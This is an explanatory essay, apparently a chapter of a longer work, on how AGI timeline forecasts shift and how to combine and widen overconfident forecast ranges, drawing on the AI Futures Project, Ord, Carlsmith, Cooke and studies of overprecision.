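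A related rule is easier to apply to timelines. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, that probability should later reach 50% at most one time in five. If it reached 50% more often, more than 10% of such events would happen, because half of those that reach 50% should happen. So a calibrated forecaster's median date should move as early as their previous 10th percentile at most one time in five.

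| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

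In mid-2024, Lifland's median moved earlier than 2036, the 10th percentile of the 2021 forecast. This is some evidence that the 2021 range was too narrow at the early end, but a shift like this could happen to a calibrated forecaster up to a fifth of the time. The milestone also changed slightly, from transformative AI to AGI.

Kokotajlo's forecast changed most during 2020, when it moved from about 2050 to 2030. The earlier figures are rough, because the AI Futures Project inferred them from the probability he gave for 2040, and the November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", not AGI. His early change and Lifland's later one both responded to the same surprising run of progress in language models, so they don't count as two separate tests.

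Later movement has been small compared with the stated ranges. From the end of 2022 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to the end of 2030. It was about four and a half years away at the start and about five at the end, though newspapers treated the change as a retreat. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any year, a forecaster who learned only that it had not yet arrived should keep the median the same number of years away. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this change to faster growth in METR's time horizons and impressive new coding models.

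Ranges should narrow over time, on average. The AI Futures Project agreed when a reader asked about this, but added that uncertainty could easily grow if AGI started to look further away, because the distribution has such a long tail of late dates. On Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the middle half narrowed from almost 16 years wide when 1,437 people had made forecasts to between 11 and 12 years at 1,499 forecasters and about eight and a half at 1,900. The median stayed between April 2030 and January 2032 at all three points. The site's forecasts were much less steady over a longer period, with the predicted wait for AGI falling from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

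Survey forecasts also move because researchers' answers are noisy. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 researchers the same question in 2016 and 2019, and their combined median moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant with so few people. Among researchers in general, the median moved only from 2058 to 2060. Noise can shift a median without any news about AI, and the shift would register as overreaction in Augenblick and Rabin's test.

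Forecasters can also update too slowly. Lifland's median became earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. A long run in one direction suggests that each change was too small, although it could also mean that the news kept surprising everyone in the same way. Mowshowitz argued that many of the November 2026 updates came months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster progress.

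### When the model itself is wrong

A simulation can vary every input and still leave out the possibility that its equations are wrong. The blogger titotal made this objection to the AI 2027 timelines in June 2025. Those timelines drew on two models of when AI would become a superhuman coder, roughly as good as a company's best programmers but much faster and cheaper. One model extended METR's trend in time horizons. In some of its simulations the time horizon doubled at a steady rate, but in many others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

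The choice between these curves has an enormous effect. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.5 months.

| | 10 more doublings | 20 more doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 90 months | never |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 40 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Ten doublings multiply the horizon by about 1,000, so even if today's AI could handle only tasks a thousand times shorter, the forecast date would be only about ten months later. The range of dates from such simulations mostly reflects the assumed curve. titotal argued that the evidence for this curve was weak and that it did not fit past data well.

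The forecasters accepted several of titotal's points. They agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent a typical run of the model, and that their forecast for the RE-Bench benchmark was inconsistent with their forecast for time horizons. They also dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, which relied on the gap between companies' public and internal models, but still thought that growth might accelerate. They paid titotal $500 for finding the errors.

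The criticism undermined the model more than the published ranges. The two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for the chance that the models might be flawed or missing something important. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* lists that median with a range from 2026 to after 2050. In July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, Lifland moved the median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, a small change for a range that wide.

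Readers can't check an adjustment like this in the way titotal checked the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that the forecasters' overall views rest partly on their modelling and partly on intuition. In January 2026, Lifland's adjustments put the automation of coding a year and a half later than in the model, and the arrival of AGI a year and a half earlier. These may be good judgements, but the width of the final range depends on how well one person can guess the size of an unknown error.

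Events in 2026 suggest that the newer model also left out a lot. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had slightly shortened their timelines and that better modelling had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they worked out from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%.

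The miss may be smaller than it looks, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. But if 1.7 is about right, the model missed badly on a forecast three months ahead. titotal had mainly worried that the original model made early dates look too likely, but this miss was in the other direction. Model uncertainty can shift a forecast either way, so adding only later dates accounts for just part of it.

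One method behind the November forecast keeps the existing model but uses only the simulations that match METR's estimate. This gives a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The method is sensible if the equations are right and the inputs were wrong. But the selected simulations all come from a small, extreme part of a model that had just failed, and there is little reason to trust its equations most in the cases furthest from what its builders expected. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the failure but reached no firm conclusion. They also used simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

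### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks the debate between short and long timelines is a mistake, and that most people should have broad timelines instead. His main argument is that well-informed people from different fields reach very different conclusions, and nobody is in a good position to judge all of their evidence. A narrow range therefore implies that other forecasters are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do, but if they are your equals, they should do so about half the time.

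Ord adds that many people who seem to expect AGI within a narrow range of dates don't. Kokotajlo is famous for expecting AGI soon, but in early 2026 he gave only a 27% chance to its arriving by 2028, the peak of his distribution. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in later ones. Summarising this forecast as "four years" would mislead almost everyone who heard it.

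The argument from disagreement depends on the assumption that the forecasters are equally well informed. One reader, who gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, found that deferring to other experts made little difference, widening the distribution a bit and moving the median somewhat later. This is reasonable if the reader knows things that the others don't. Suppose you give AGI an 80% chance by 2035 and another expert gives it 20%. Your probability should fall to 50% if you trust the two views equally, but only to 74% if you are 90% sure that yours is better informed.

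Nearly everyone who disagrees about AI timelines can find a reason to think they are better informed. Employees of AI companies see unreleased models, economists know how slowly earlier technologies spread, and superforecasters have the best records on other subjects. The forecasts scored so far don't show who is right, because people with good short-range records still disagree about the distant future.

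The same reader noted that when forecasters adjust their views towards one another, they can create a cascade, in which people who seem to be independent repeat a few original opinions. To avoid this, the reader usually publishes probabilities close to the ones they would give if they deferred to no one. Anyone combining published forecasts needs to know whether they were made before or after deferring to others. A forecaster's range before deferring should be narrower than their final range, so a narrow published range isn't always a sign of overconfidence.

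Others accept broad timelines but deny that they change what people should do. Work aimed at early arrival may have more effect, because fewer people are doing it now, it would apply to a world more like today's, and an early arrival is probably more dangerous. Much of it would also be useful if AI came later. Ord agrees that governments and academics should prepare more for early arrival. But he estimated only a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. For someone who accepted the forecasts of November 2026, the project would keep much less.

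A broad range can still miss an outcome that a narrower one covers. Ord's own 80% range is decades wider than Kokotajlo's, but all the extra width is on the late side. It begins in 2029, two years after Kokotajlo's, so if transformative AI arrived in 2027 or 2028, only Kokotajlo's range would include it.

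## Combining estimates made by different methods

A reader who has seen both Kokotajlo's timeline and Ord's may want to combine them into one range. Forecasters face the same problem when they estimate a single quantity in several ways. If the estimates agree and their errors have separate causes, the combined range can be narrower than any single estimate's. If they disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow, the combined range should usually be wider. Estimates can also agree because they share assumptions, in which case their agreement is little reason for confidence.

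### How shared errors limit an average

Suppose n methods estimate the same quantity, each with an error whose standard deviation is σ, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The error of the average then has this variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

variance = σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

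If n methods each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is σ² × (1 − r)/n + σ² × r. Adding methods shrinks only the first term. Four methods together therefore have half the standard error of one if r is 0, but even a hundred are no better than one if r is 1.

The table shows the standard deviation of the average as a multiple of σ.

| Correlation | 3 methods | 10 methods | Unlimited methods | Independent methods that an unlimited number is worth |
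|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) called the upper limits on the combined precision of dependent sources "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

A single shared input can make the estimates from different methods highly correlated. Suppose several methods each estimate the compute AGI needs by multiplying the brain's processing power by their own factor. If the brain figure and the factor are each uncertain by one order of magnitude, half of each method's variance comes from the brain figure, so r is 0.5. Three such methods provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Five of Cotra's six anchors, with 80% of the weight, use the same figure of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain,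 so an error in that figure would shift all five estimates in the same direction.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that forecasters often have similar training, models and information, which makes their errors highly correlated. It recommends combining different types of model or different sources of information.

A modeller can account for known shared inputs by drawing one value for each input per simulation run and using that value in every method. The modeller can't do this for a shared mistake that nobody has noticed.

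### Three estimates that disagree

As a made-up example, suppose three methods give estimates of 10^28, 10^30 and 10^34 FLOP for the compute needed for advanced AI, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The average of the exponents is 30.7.

If the three errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or 0.58, orders of magnitude. But independent estimates with errors of the stated size would disagree as much as these do only about once in 11,000 cases. At least one method must be less accurate than stated, so 0.58 is too small.

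Particle physicists deal with such disagreements by using a scale factor called the Birge ratio, after the Raymond Birge who recommended too low a value for the speed of light. It compares how far the estimates are from their average with how far they should be:

Birge ratio = √(sum of squared normalised distances from the average / (n − 1))

The three distances are −2.67, −0.67 and 3.33, and their squares add up to 18.7. The ratio is √(18.7/2), or 3.06. Multiplying 0.58 by this ratio gives a standard error of 1.76.

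Physicists often need this correction. Hanson counted 64 tables of particle data with at least three entries and found that the Particle Data Group had enlarged the uncertainty in half of them, by an average factor of 2.0. The group had already left out some measurements that it considered unreliable.

Medical researchers who pool clinical trials often use a random-effects model instead. It assumes that each method has its own bias and that these biases vary around zero. In the compute example, the estimates have a variance of 9.33 around their average. Their stated uncertainties account for 1 of the 9.33, and the biases account for the other 8.33. The standard error of the average is √((1 + 8.33)/3), which is again 1.76.

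The two procedures agree here only because the three stated uncertainties are equal. If the 10^28 method had a stated standard deviation of 0.1, it would dominate the Birge-ratio average, which would be about 10^28.1, because the Birge ratio doesn't change how much weight each estimate gets. A random-effects model would weight the three almost equally and give about 10^30.6. Random effects are therefore safer when one forecaster may be much more overconfident than the others.

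Both procedures assume that the methods' errors tend to cancel. An equal mixture avoids this assumption by giving each method a one-third chance of being right and averaging their probabilities. Its variance is the average of the methods' variances (1) plus the variance of their central estimates (6.22), so its standard deviation is 2.7.

| Procedure | Standard deviation | 90% range (FLOP) | Question it answers |
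|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.58 | 10^29.7 to 10^31.6 | How far off is the average if the errors are independent and as small as stated? |
| Birge ratio or random effects | 1.76 | 10^27.8 to 10^33.6 | How far off is the average if the errors are larger than stated but tend to cancel? |
| Equal mixture | 2.7 | 10^27.0 to 10^35.0 | Where is the truth if one method is right and nobody knows which? |

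The second range is less reliable than it looks, because three estimates are too few to measure the Birge ratio well. Allowing for this with a Student-t distribution extends the range to about 10^25.5 to 10^35.8, which is wider than the mixture's range.

If three more methods gave the same three answers, the standard error after applying the Birge ratio would fall to 1.1, but the mixture's standard deviation would stay at 2.7, because more methods don't reduce the uncertainty if only one of them is right.

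The Birge ratio suits repeated measurements of one constant, rather than estimates based on rival theories of what AI needs. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors have medians of 10^28 and 10^41 FLOP, and their geometric mean of 10^34.5 does not follow from either theory. Cotra instead used a mixture, which gives weight to both theories.

A mixture needs weights, and changing them affects the ends of its range unevenly. In the invented example, cutting the weight of the 10^34 method from a third to 10%, and splitting the rest equally between the other methods, lowers the top of the 90% range from 10^35 to 10^34. Cutting it further, to 4%, lowers the top to 10^32. A forecaster who can't say whether a theory deserves 4% or 10% therefore can't state the top of the range to within two orders of magnitude. A mixture also leaves out any theory nobody has proposed, unless the forecaster reserves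 some weight for it, as Cotra did with 10%.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

A mixture averages the probabilities that different forecasts give to the same outcome. Another option is to average the forecasts' quantiles (points such as percentiles), so the combined 5th percentile is the average of their 5th percentiles, and likewise for the 95th.

Suppose one forecaster's 90% range for the arrival of AGI is 2028 to 2034, another's is 2045 to 2075, and both forecasts are normal distributions. Averaging their probabilities gives a 90% range of about 2029 to 2072. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of mid-2036 to mid-2054 and puts a 45% chance on the years between 2034 and 2045, although neither forecaster gives those years more than 5%.

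*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that the spread of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are. In the compute example, the average's standard deviation would be 1.0 even if the three estimates were 10^10, 10^30 and 10^50.

Even so, there is a theoretical argument for averaging quantiles. Taylor and Meng (2023) explain in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasters gives a distribution that is too wide. Each forecaster has already allowed for being wrong, and averaging the probabilities adds the disagreement between forecasters. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that this excess width grows with the disagreement. Quantile averages are better calibrated in this case, but not fully.

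The argument depends on the forecasters being calibrated. The next table gives the typical results for two forecasters who each state a standard deviation of 1.

| Forecasters' actual errors | Error of their average | Spread of mixture | Spread of quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated, independent | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Three times as large, independent | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Three times as large, correlation 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

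If the forecasters are calibrated, both combinations are too wide, and the mixture is the wider of the two. If they are badly overconfident but make independent errors, the mixture is about right, because the spread among their forecasts reflects the size of their errors. If they are just as overconfident but share most of their errors, both combinations are too narrow.

Studies of real forecasts give mixed results, as the table suggests they would. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) found that averaging quantiles worked better for American economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, both when the averaged probabilities were overconfident and when they were underconfident. In Taylor and Meng's review, averaging probabilities worked better in two studies of electricity prices and averaging quantiles worked better in one.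 The two methods did about equally well for ocean wave heights.

In the largest comparison using expert judgement, mixtures were far better calibrated than quantile averages. Cooke used 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields, including 580 whose true values the researchers knew. Cooke then applied a statistical test that a calibrated forecast would fail 5% of the time, or in two or three of the 49 studies. Equal mixtures failed in two. Quantile averages failed in 28, and in 15 of those they did so badly that a calibrated forecast would do as badly less than once in a thousand cases.

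Only about a quarter of the individual experts passed the same test, so these studies resemble the overconfident cases in the table. But most of the studies had fewer than 15 test questions, too few to show whether the mixtures were somewhat too wide.

Averaging quantiles can still improve on individual forecasts. In *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, Park and Budescu reanalysed two earlier experiments, including Soll and Klayman's, and found that several simple ways of combining people's ranges reduced overconfidence. Averaging the ends of the ranges usually moves the centre closer to the truth, although the combined range is no wider than the average individual range.

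Many surveys report the median forecast. Taking the median of the probabilities gives the same distribution as taking the median of the quantiles, so these surveys don't have to choose between the two. But the median can hide disagreement. For example, the median of the three compute forecasts is the middle one, 10^30 with a standard deviation of 1.

If a group has a track record, analysts can use it to choose how much spread to use. Taylor and Meng propose a combination that lies between the two averages and can be tuned to past results. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes mixtures whose spread analysts can adjust in a similar way. Cooke's best results came from weighting experts by their answers to test questions, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them.

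Without such a record for AGI, averaging probabilities is safer, because experts' ranges are usually too narrow and AI forecasters disagree widely. Averaging quantiles is more useful for interpolation. If experts have given ranges for progress by 2030 and by 2040, averaging the quantiles gives a sensible range for 2035, whereas averaging the probabilities could give a range wider than either.

### Four methods for the brain's computing power

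The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second that Cotra used came from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which combined several methods by judgement. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The ranges below also appear in Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. The functional method has two rows because Carlsmith applied it to two parts of the visual system.

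| Method | Result (FLOP per second) | Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic: model the signals between brain cells | 10^13 to 10^17 | most weight |
| Functional: scale up from AI that recognises images, as the visual cortex does | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low |
| Functional: scale up from AI that predicts the activity of cells in the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 | even weaker evidence that it is too low |
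| Limit: the most a computer could do on the brain's energy, given the minimum cost of erasing information | about 7 × 10^21 | the requirement is unlikely to be higher, but this isn't certain |
| Communication: compare how fast brains and computers move information | 10^14 or less in one estimate, 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 in another | not checked |

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

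Averaging the estimates would have given a very different answer. If we treat the first three ranges as independent 90% ranges, which Carlsmith did not do, their weighted average is about 10^16.1, with a 90% range from 10^14.9 to 10^17.3. The chance of a requirement above 10^21 would then be less than one in a billion.

The agreement in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. The mechanistic range covers sending signals between cells, deciding when a cell fires, and learning. Carlsmith estimated each at roughly 10^13 to 10^17, but these three similar ranges are closer to one estimate than to three. He described the low and high choices as "neither principled nor fully independent". He began with one FLOP for each signal that arrives at a connection between cells, then allowed 10 to 100 times more for complications.

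The mechanistic estimate and one of the communication estimates both use the number of signals passing between cells, so a mistake in that number would affect both. The visual cortex estimate starts from different evidence, the computing power that a working AI system uses. But it also depends on two figures that Carlsmith called "very made-up": how much of the cortex's capacity goes into recognising images, and how much more computing power a fully human-level system would take.

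The limit method is harder to classify. Carlsmith treats the physical arguments as independent evidence, since some of them would hold even if the other methods' assumptions were wrong. But he also accepts the limit partly because the other methods give lower numbers, so treating the limit as separate confirmation of those numbers would count some of the evidence twice.

All four methods also depend on whom Carlsmith interviewed. He warns that the selection of experts may have favoured people who thought the brain needed less computing power. That would lower several estimates together, so comparing them would not reveal the bias.

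The methods estimate different things. The mechanistic and functional methods estimate an amount of computation that would be enough, while the limit method gives a ceiling. Carlsmith compares the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks would be enough for a new one but not the fewest it would need. Averaging the methods' results would make no sense. Carlsmith was right to use the methods to check one another and to keep a long upper tail.

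### Three methods for dating automated coding

Methods with very different inputs can produce similar dates. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the estimates of the compute requirement in Cotra's model spanned 17 orders of magnitude, yet four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050. He asked whether such agreement was a sign of truth or a reason for suspicion. One reason to discount the agreement is that all six anchors used the same or similar growth rates, so the error in those rates made every date too late.

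The same question arises for a more recent forecast. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated when AI would become an automated coder, meaning that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each applied three methods:

- **Coding uplift:** estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and extend the trend to the speed-up expected of an automated coder.
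- **Revenue:** relate the leading AI company's revenue to the capability of its models, and guess how much it would earn when automated coding arrives.
- **Time horizon:** extend the trend in METR's measurements to the length of task that an automated coder could handle.

Each forecaster combined the three estimates in a weighted mixture, giving the most weight to coding uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that he had reached almost the same date with each method "independently", and considered this "some reason to be somewhat more confident". He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied.

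When the central estimates of several forecasts agree, the variance of their mixture is the average of their variances, so the agreement does not make the mixture narrower. Kokotajlo's extra confidence was therefore his own judgement, and it is justified only if the methods' errors are largely independent.

The uplift method's result depends heavily on the forecaster's guesses. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. His median for the same milestone was already mid-2028 in the spring, according to the AI Futures Project's previous update.

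The table changes one of these guesses at a time.

| Assumption | Months until automated coding |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | 21 |
| Current uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound | 44 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic surveys after a correction | 15 |
| Uplift of 32 at automated coding, the full model's median | 25 |

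These alternatives give dates from September 2027 to April 2030. The revenue and time-horizon methods also require someone to guess what level corresponds to an automated coder. A forecaster who already expects a date around 2028 may find the guesses that lead there more plausible, even without calculating the result. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results before choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simplified uplift model's results before setting his parameters.

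Avoiding the results is a useful precaution, like the random number that hid the answer from the physicists looking for free quarks. But those physicists could not tell which answer their choices favoured, while forecasters can see that a shorter doubling time brings the date forward. The forecasters also influenced one another. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, who thought uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys suggested.

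The methods also have most of their modeling in common. Each one estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the same model then calculates when AI companies will reach that amount. If the model overestimates how quickly computing power will grow, all three dates will be too early. Halstead noted that the model's input data were rough and had not been updated since December. The uplift and revenue methods also both use figures from Anthropic, so an unusual year at that company could affect both.

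Agreement alone can't show whether the methods are accurate or merely similar. For example, three methods might give dates within six months of one another. The invented errors below, in months, illustrate three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Error of each method | Part shared by all three | Chance of agreeing within six months | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and independent | 6 | 0 | 24% | 3.5 |
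| Inaccurate and independent | 18 | 0 | 3% | 10 |
| Inaccurate, with mostly shared errors | 18 | 17 | 24% | 17 |

The agreement is strong evidence against the second explanation, but it doesn't help distinguish the first from the third. What is known about how the forecasters produced these dates favours something like the third.

Kokotajlo cited a fourth method, which compares actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. Progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which implied automated coding in mid-2027, or early 2028 if the pace was 60%. He called this another interesting convergence, but mid-2027 was only about a year away, compared with 21 months for the uplift calculation. The pace estimate also draws on the same group's scenario and uses coding uplift as one of its measures.

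Comparing the three methods still has some value as a check. The time-horizon method is seriously weak because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have or how sharply the trend will accelerate. If that method had given 2028 and the other two 2035, the forecasters would have had good reason to doubt it. Agreement makes a large error of this kind less likely, and Kokotajlo claimed only a modest increase in confidence from it. But if the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the three reduces the standard deviation by only 7%. His co-authors, Lifland and Halstead, adjusted their forecasts for errors that the model might contain. METR's report pointed to such an error less than three months later, and comparing the methods had not revealed it.

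Adding forecasters might improve AI forecasts more than adding methods. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared the two for people estimating correlations, and found that adding experts generally improved accuracy much more. AI dates are harder to estimate, so the result may not carry over. The AI Futures Project could test whether it does by asking forecasters who expect AGI much later to set the parameters before they see the results, and by running the same three methods through a model that someone else has built.

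## Correcting ranges that are too narrow

A combined range is still too narrow if all the forecasters make the same mistake. Psychologists have therefore looked for ways to get people to state wider ranges, and risk analysts have worked out how much to widen a range that someone has already stated.

### Asking for the range in a different way

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the possible values into bins, such as 50–59°F and 60–69°F, and asked people to give each bin a probability instead of stating the two ends of a range. The probabilities had to add up to 100%. The researchers then started from the most likely bin and added its neighbours until the range held 90% of the probability.

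| Quantity | Participants | Coverage of 90% ranges stated directly | Coverage of 90% ranges from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh, a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which American presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The temperature results are less reliable than you might expect from the number of participants, because everyone in the Pittsburgh experiment was forecasting nearly the same thing. The actual temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F. The experiment on presidents is better evidence because it had 16 different questions.

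The bins helped by making the ranges wider, since their middles were no closer to the truth. For the presidents, the ranges from bins averaged 36 years, compared with 18 for the directly stated ranges. If errors follow a normal curve, doubling the width of the stated ranges would have raised their coverage from 54% to about 86%, so simply multiplying the widths by a fixed number might have worked at least as well as the bins.

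Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the extra width was an artefact. Someone given ten bins may put a few per cent in each, even those they consider impossible, because they think they are supposed to. To test this, Hu and Simmons asked people for a best guess, had some of them fill in bins, and then asked everyone how likely their guess was to be close. If filling in bins reduces overconfidence, the people who did so should have been less sure that their guess was close.

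In ten preregistered experiments, Hu and Simmons found that filling in bins sometimes made no difference but usually made people more confident. In one, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. They thought they had a 60% chance of being within five points, but they were that close only 38% of the time. Filling in bins raised their estimate of that chance by about four percentage points compared with doing nothing. Hu and Simmons think that spreading probability around a guess reinforces belief in it. They also found, as Haran and colleagues had, that ranges calculated from bins were usually wider than ranges people stated directly.

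When Haran and colleagues made the bins on the form narrower, people used more of them, but their ranges still became narrower. An AI forecaster who fills in one-year bins would probably give a narrower range of dates than one who fills in five-year bins. Bins also don't eliminate overconfidence. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters use them every quarter and are still badly overconfident.

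Even an artificially widened range can be more useful to a reader if it contains the true value more often. But widening the range should not make the forecaster more confident in the central estimate.

Another technique is to let someone else choose the range. Winman, Hansson and Juslin found in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given range contained the answer, instead of producing the range themselves. They developed a procedure that adjusts the range until the person's probability matches a target. For example, an interviewer who wants a 90% range might ask a forecaster for the chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2040. If the forecaster says 55%, the interviewer tries 2028 to 2050, and keeps adjusting the range until the answer is 90%.

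The improvement did not last once people went back to stating ranges directly. Haran and colleagues reported that people who had used bins first later stated wider ranges, averaging 21 years instead of 16, but Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this lasting effect in a cleaner test. It therefore seems safer to use these techniques every time than to expect their benefit to persist.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested a four-step question in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. Experts gave a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the range contained the truth. An analyst can rescale that range to any confidence level. If an expert is 60% confident in a range and errors are normally distributed, an 80% range should be about 1.5 times as wide.

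The experts were 79 epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists, who predicted disease rates or populations of marine invertebrates. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. That is much better than most earlier results, but the ranges would still have needed to be about 1.3 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time. In the two studies that compared the methods, the four-step question seemed to reduce overconfidence more than asking for an 80% range directly.

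### Training

Alpert and Raiffa's students improved after one round of feedback, but their 98% ranges still missed 23% of the time. More recent training has had similarly partial success. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman gave some national security officials a text and graph showing that earlier officials had been overconfident. Reading it took two minutes on average. These officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). About nine-tenths of the gain came from greater caution. But even the officials who read the text would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

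*The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004) tested ranges, whereas Friedman's officials gave probabilities. People who forecast a series of values were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback. They seem to have learned how much the series fluctuated, and did not simply make their ranges very wide.

This kind of learning may not transfer to other subjects. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier studies in which telling people the outcomes did not improve their calibration. It also notes that trainers often need 100 or more judgements to measure one person's miscalibration. Someone who forecasts AI progress could collect that many on benchmark scores and company revenues, and might learn how erratic those are, but could not practise in the same way on the arrival of AGI.

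The same paper reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with an AI system that was right 94% of the time, then were tested without it. Those who had seen the system give cautious probabilities became better calibrated, but those who had seen probabilities that matched its high accuracy, or only its yes-or-no answers, did not. The group that improved had mostly become more cautious, with little sign that they had become better than the others at identifying cancerous cells.

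Much of the effect of training therefore resembles widening everyone's ranges by the same factor. An analyst can do that without training anyone, if they know the right factor.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, who ran the comparison of mixtures and quantile averages described earlier, developed a method that leaves each expert's ranges alone and changes how much they count. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and also for about ten test questions from their field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. The analysts then calculate two scores for each expert:

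- **Statistical accuracy:** the probability that a calibrated expert would match the test answers at least as badly as this one did.
- **Informativeness:** how tightly the expert concentrates probability, compared with spreading it evenly over the plausible values.

In Cooke's classical model, an expert's weight is proportional to the product of their scores for statistical accuracy (how well their stated probabilities match the outcomes) and informativeness (how narrow their ranges are). Experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold get no weight. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

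Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that Cooke's method beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when they scored both on the same questions used to set Cooke's weights. A fair test uses other questions, and researchers have argued for years about how to run it.

Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and scored the forecast for the missing question. Cooke's weights performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng also left out one question at a time in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009). According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng had found a significant advantage for Cooke's weights across 28 studies, but it disappeared when they extended the analysis to 40.

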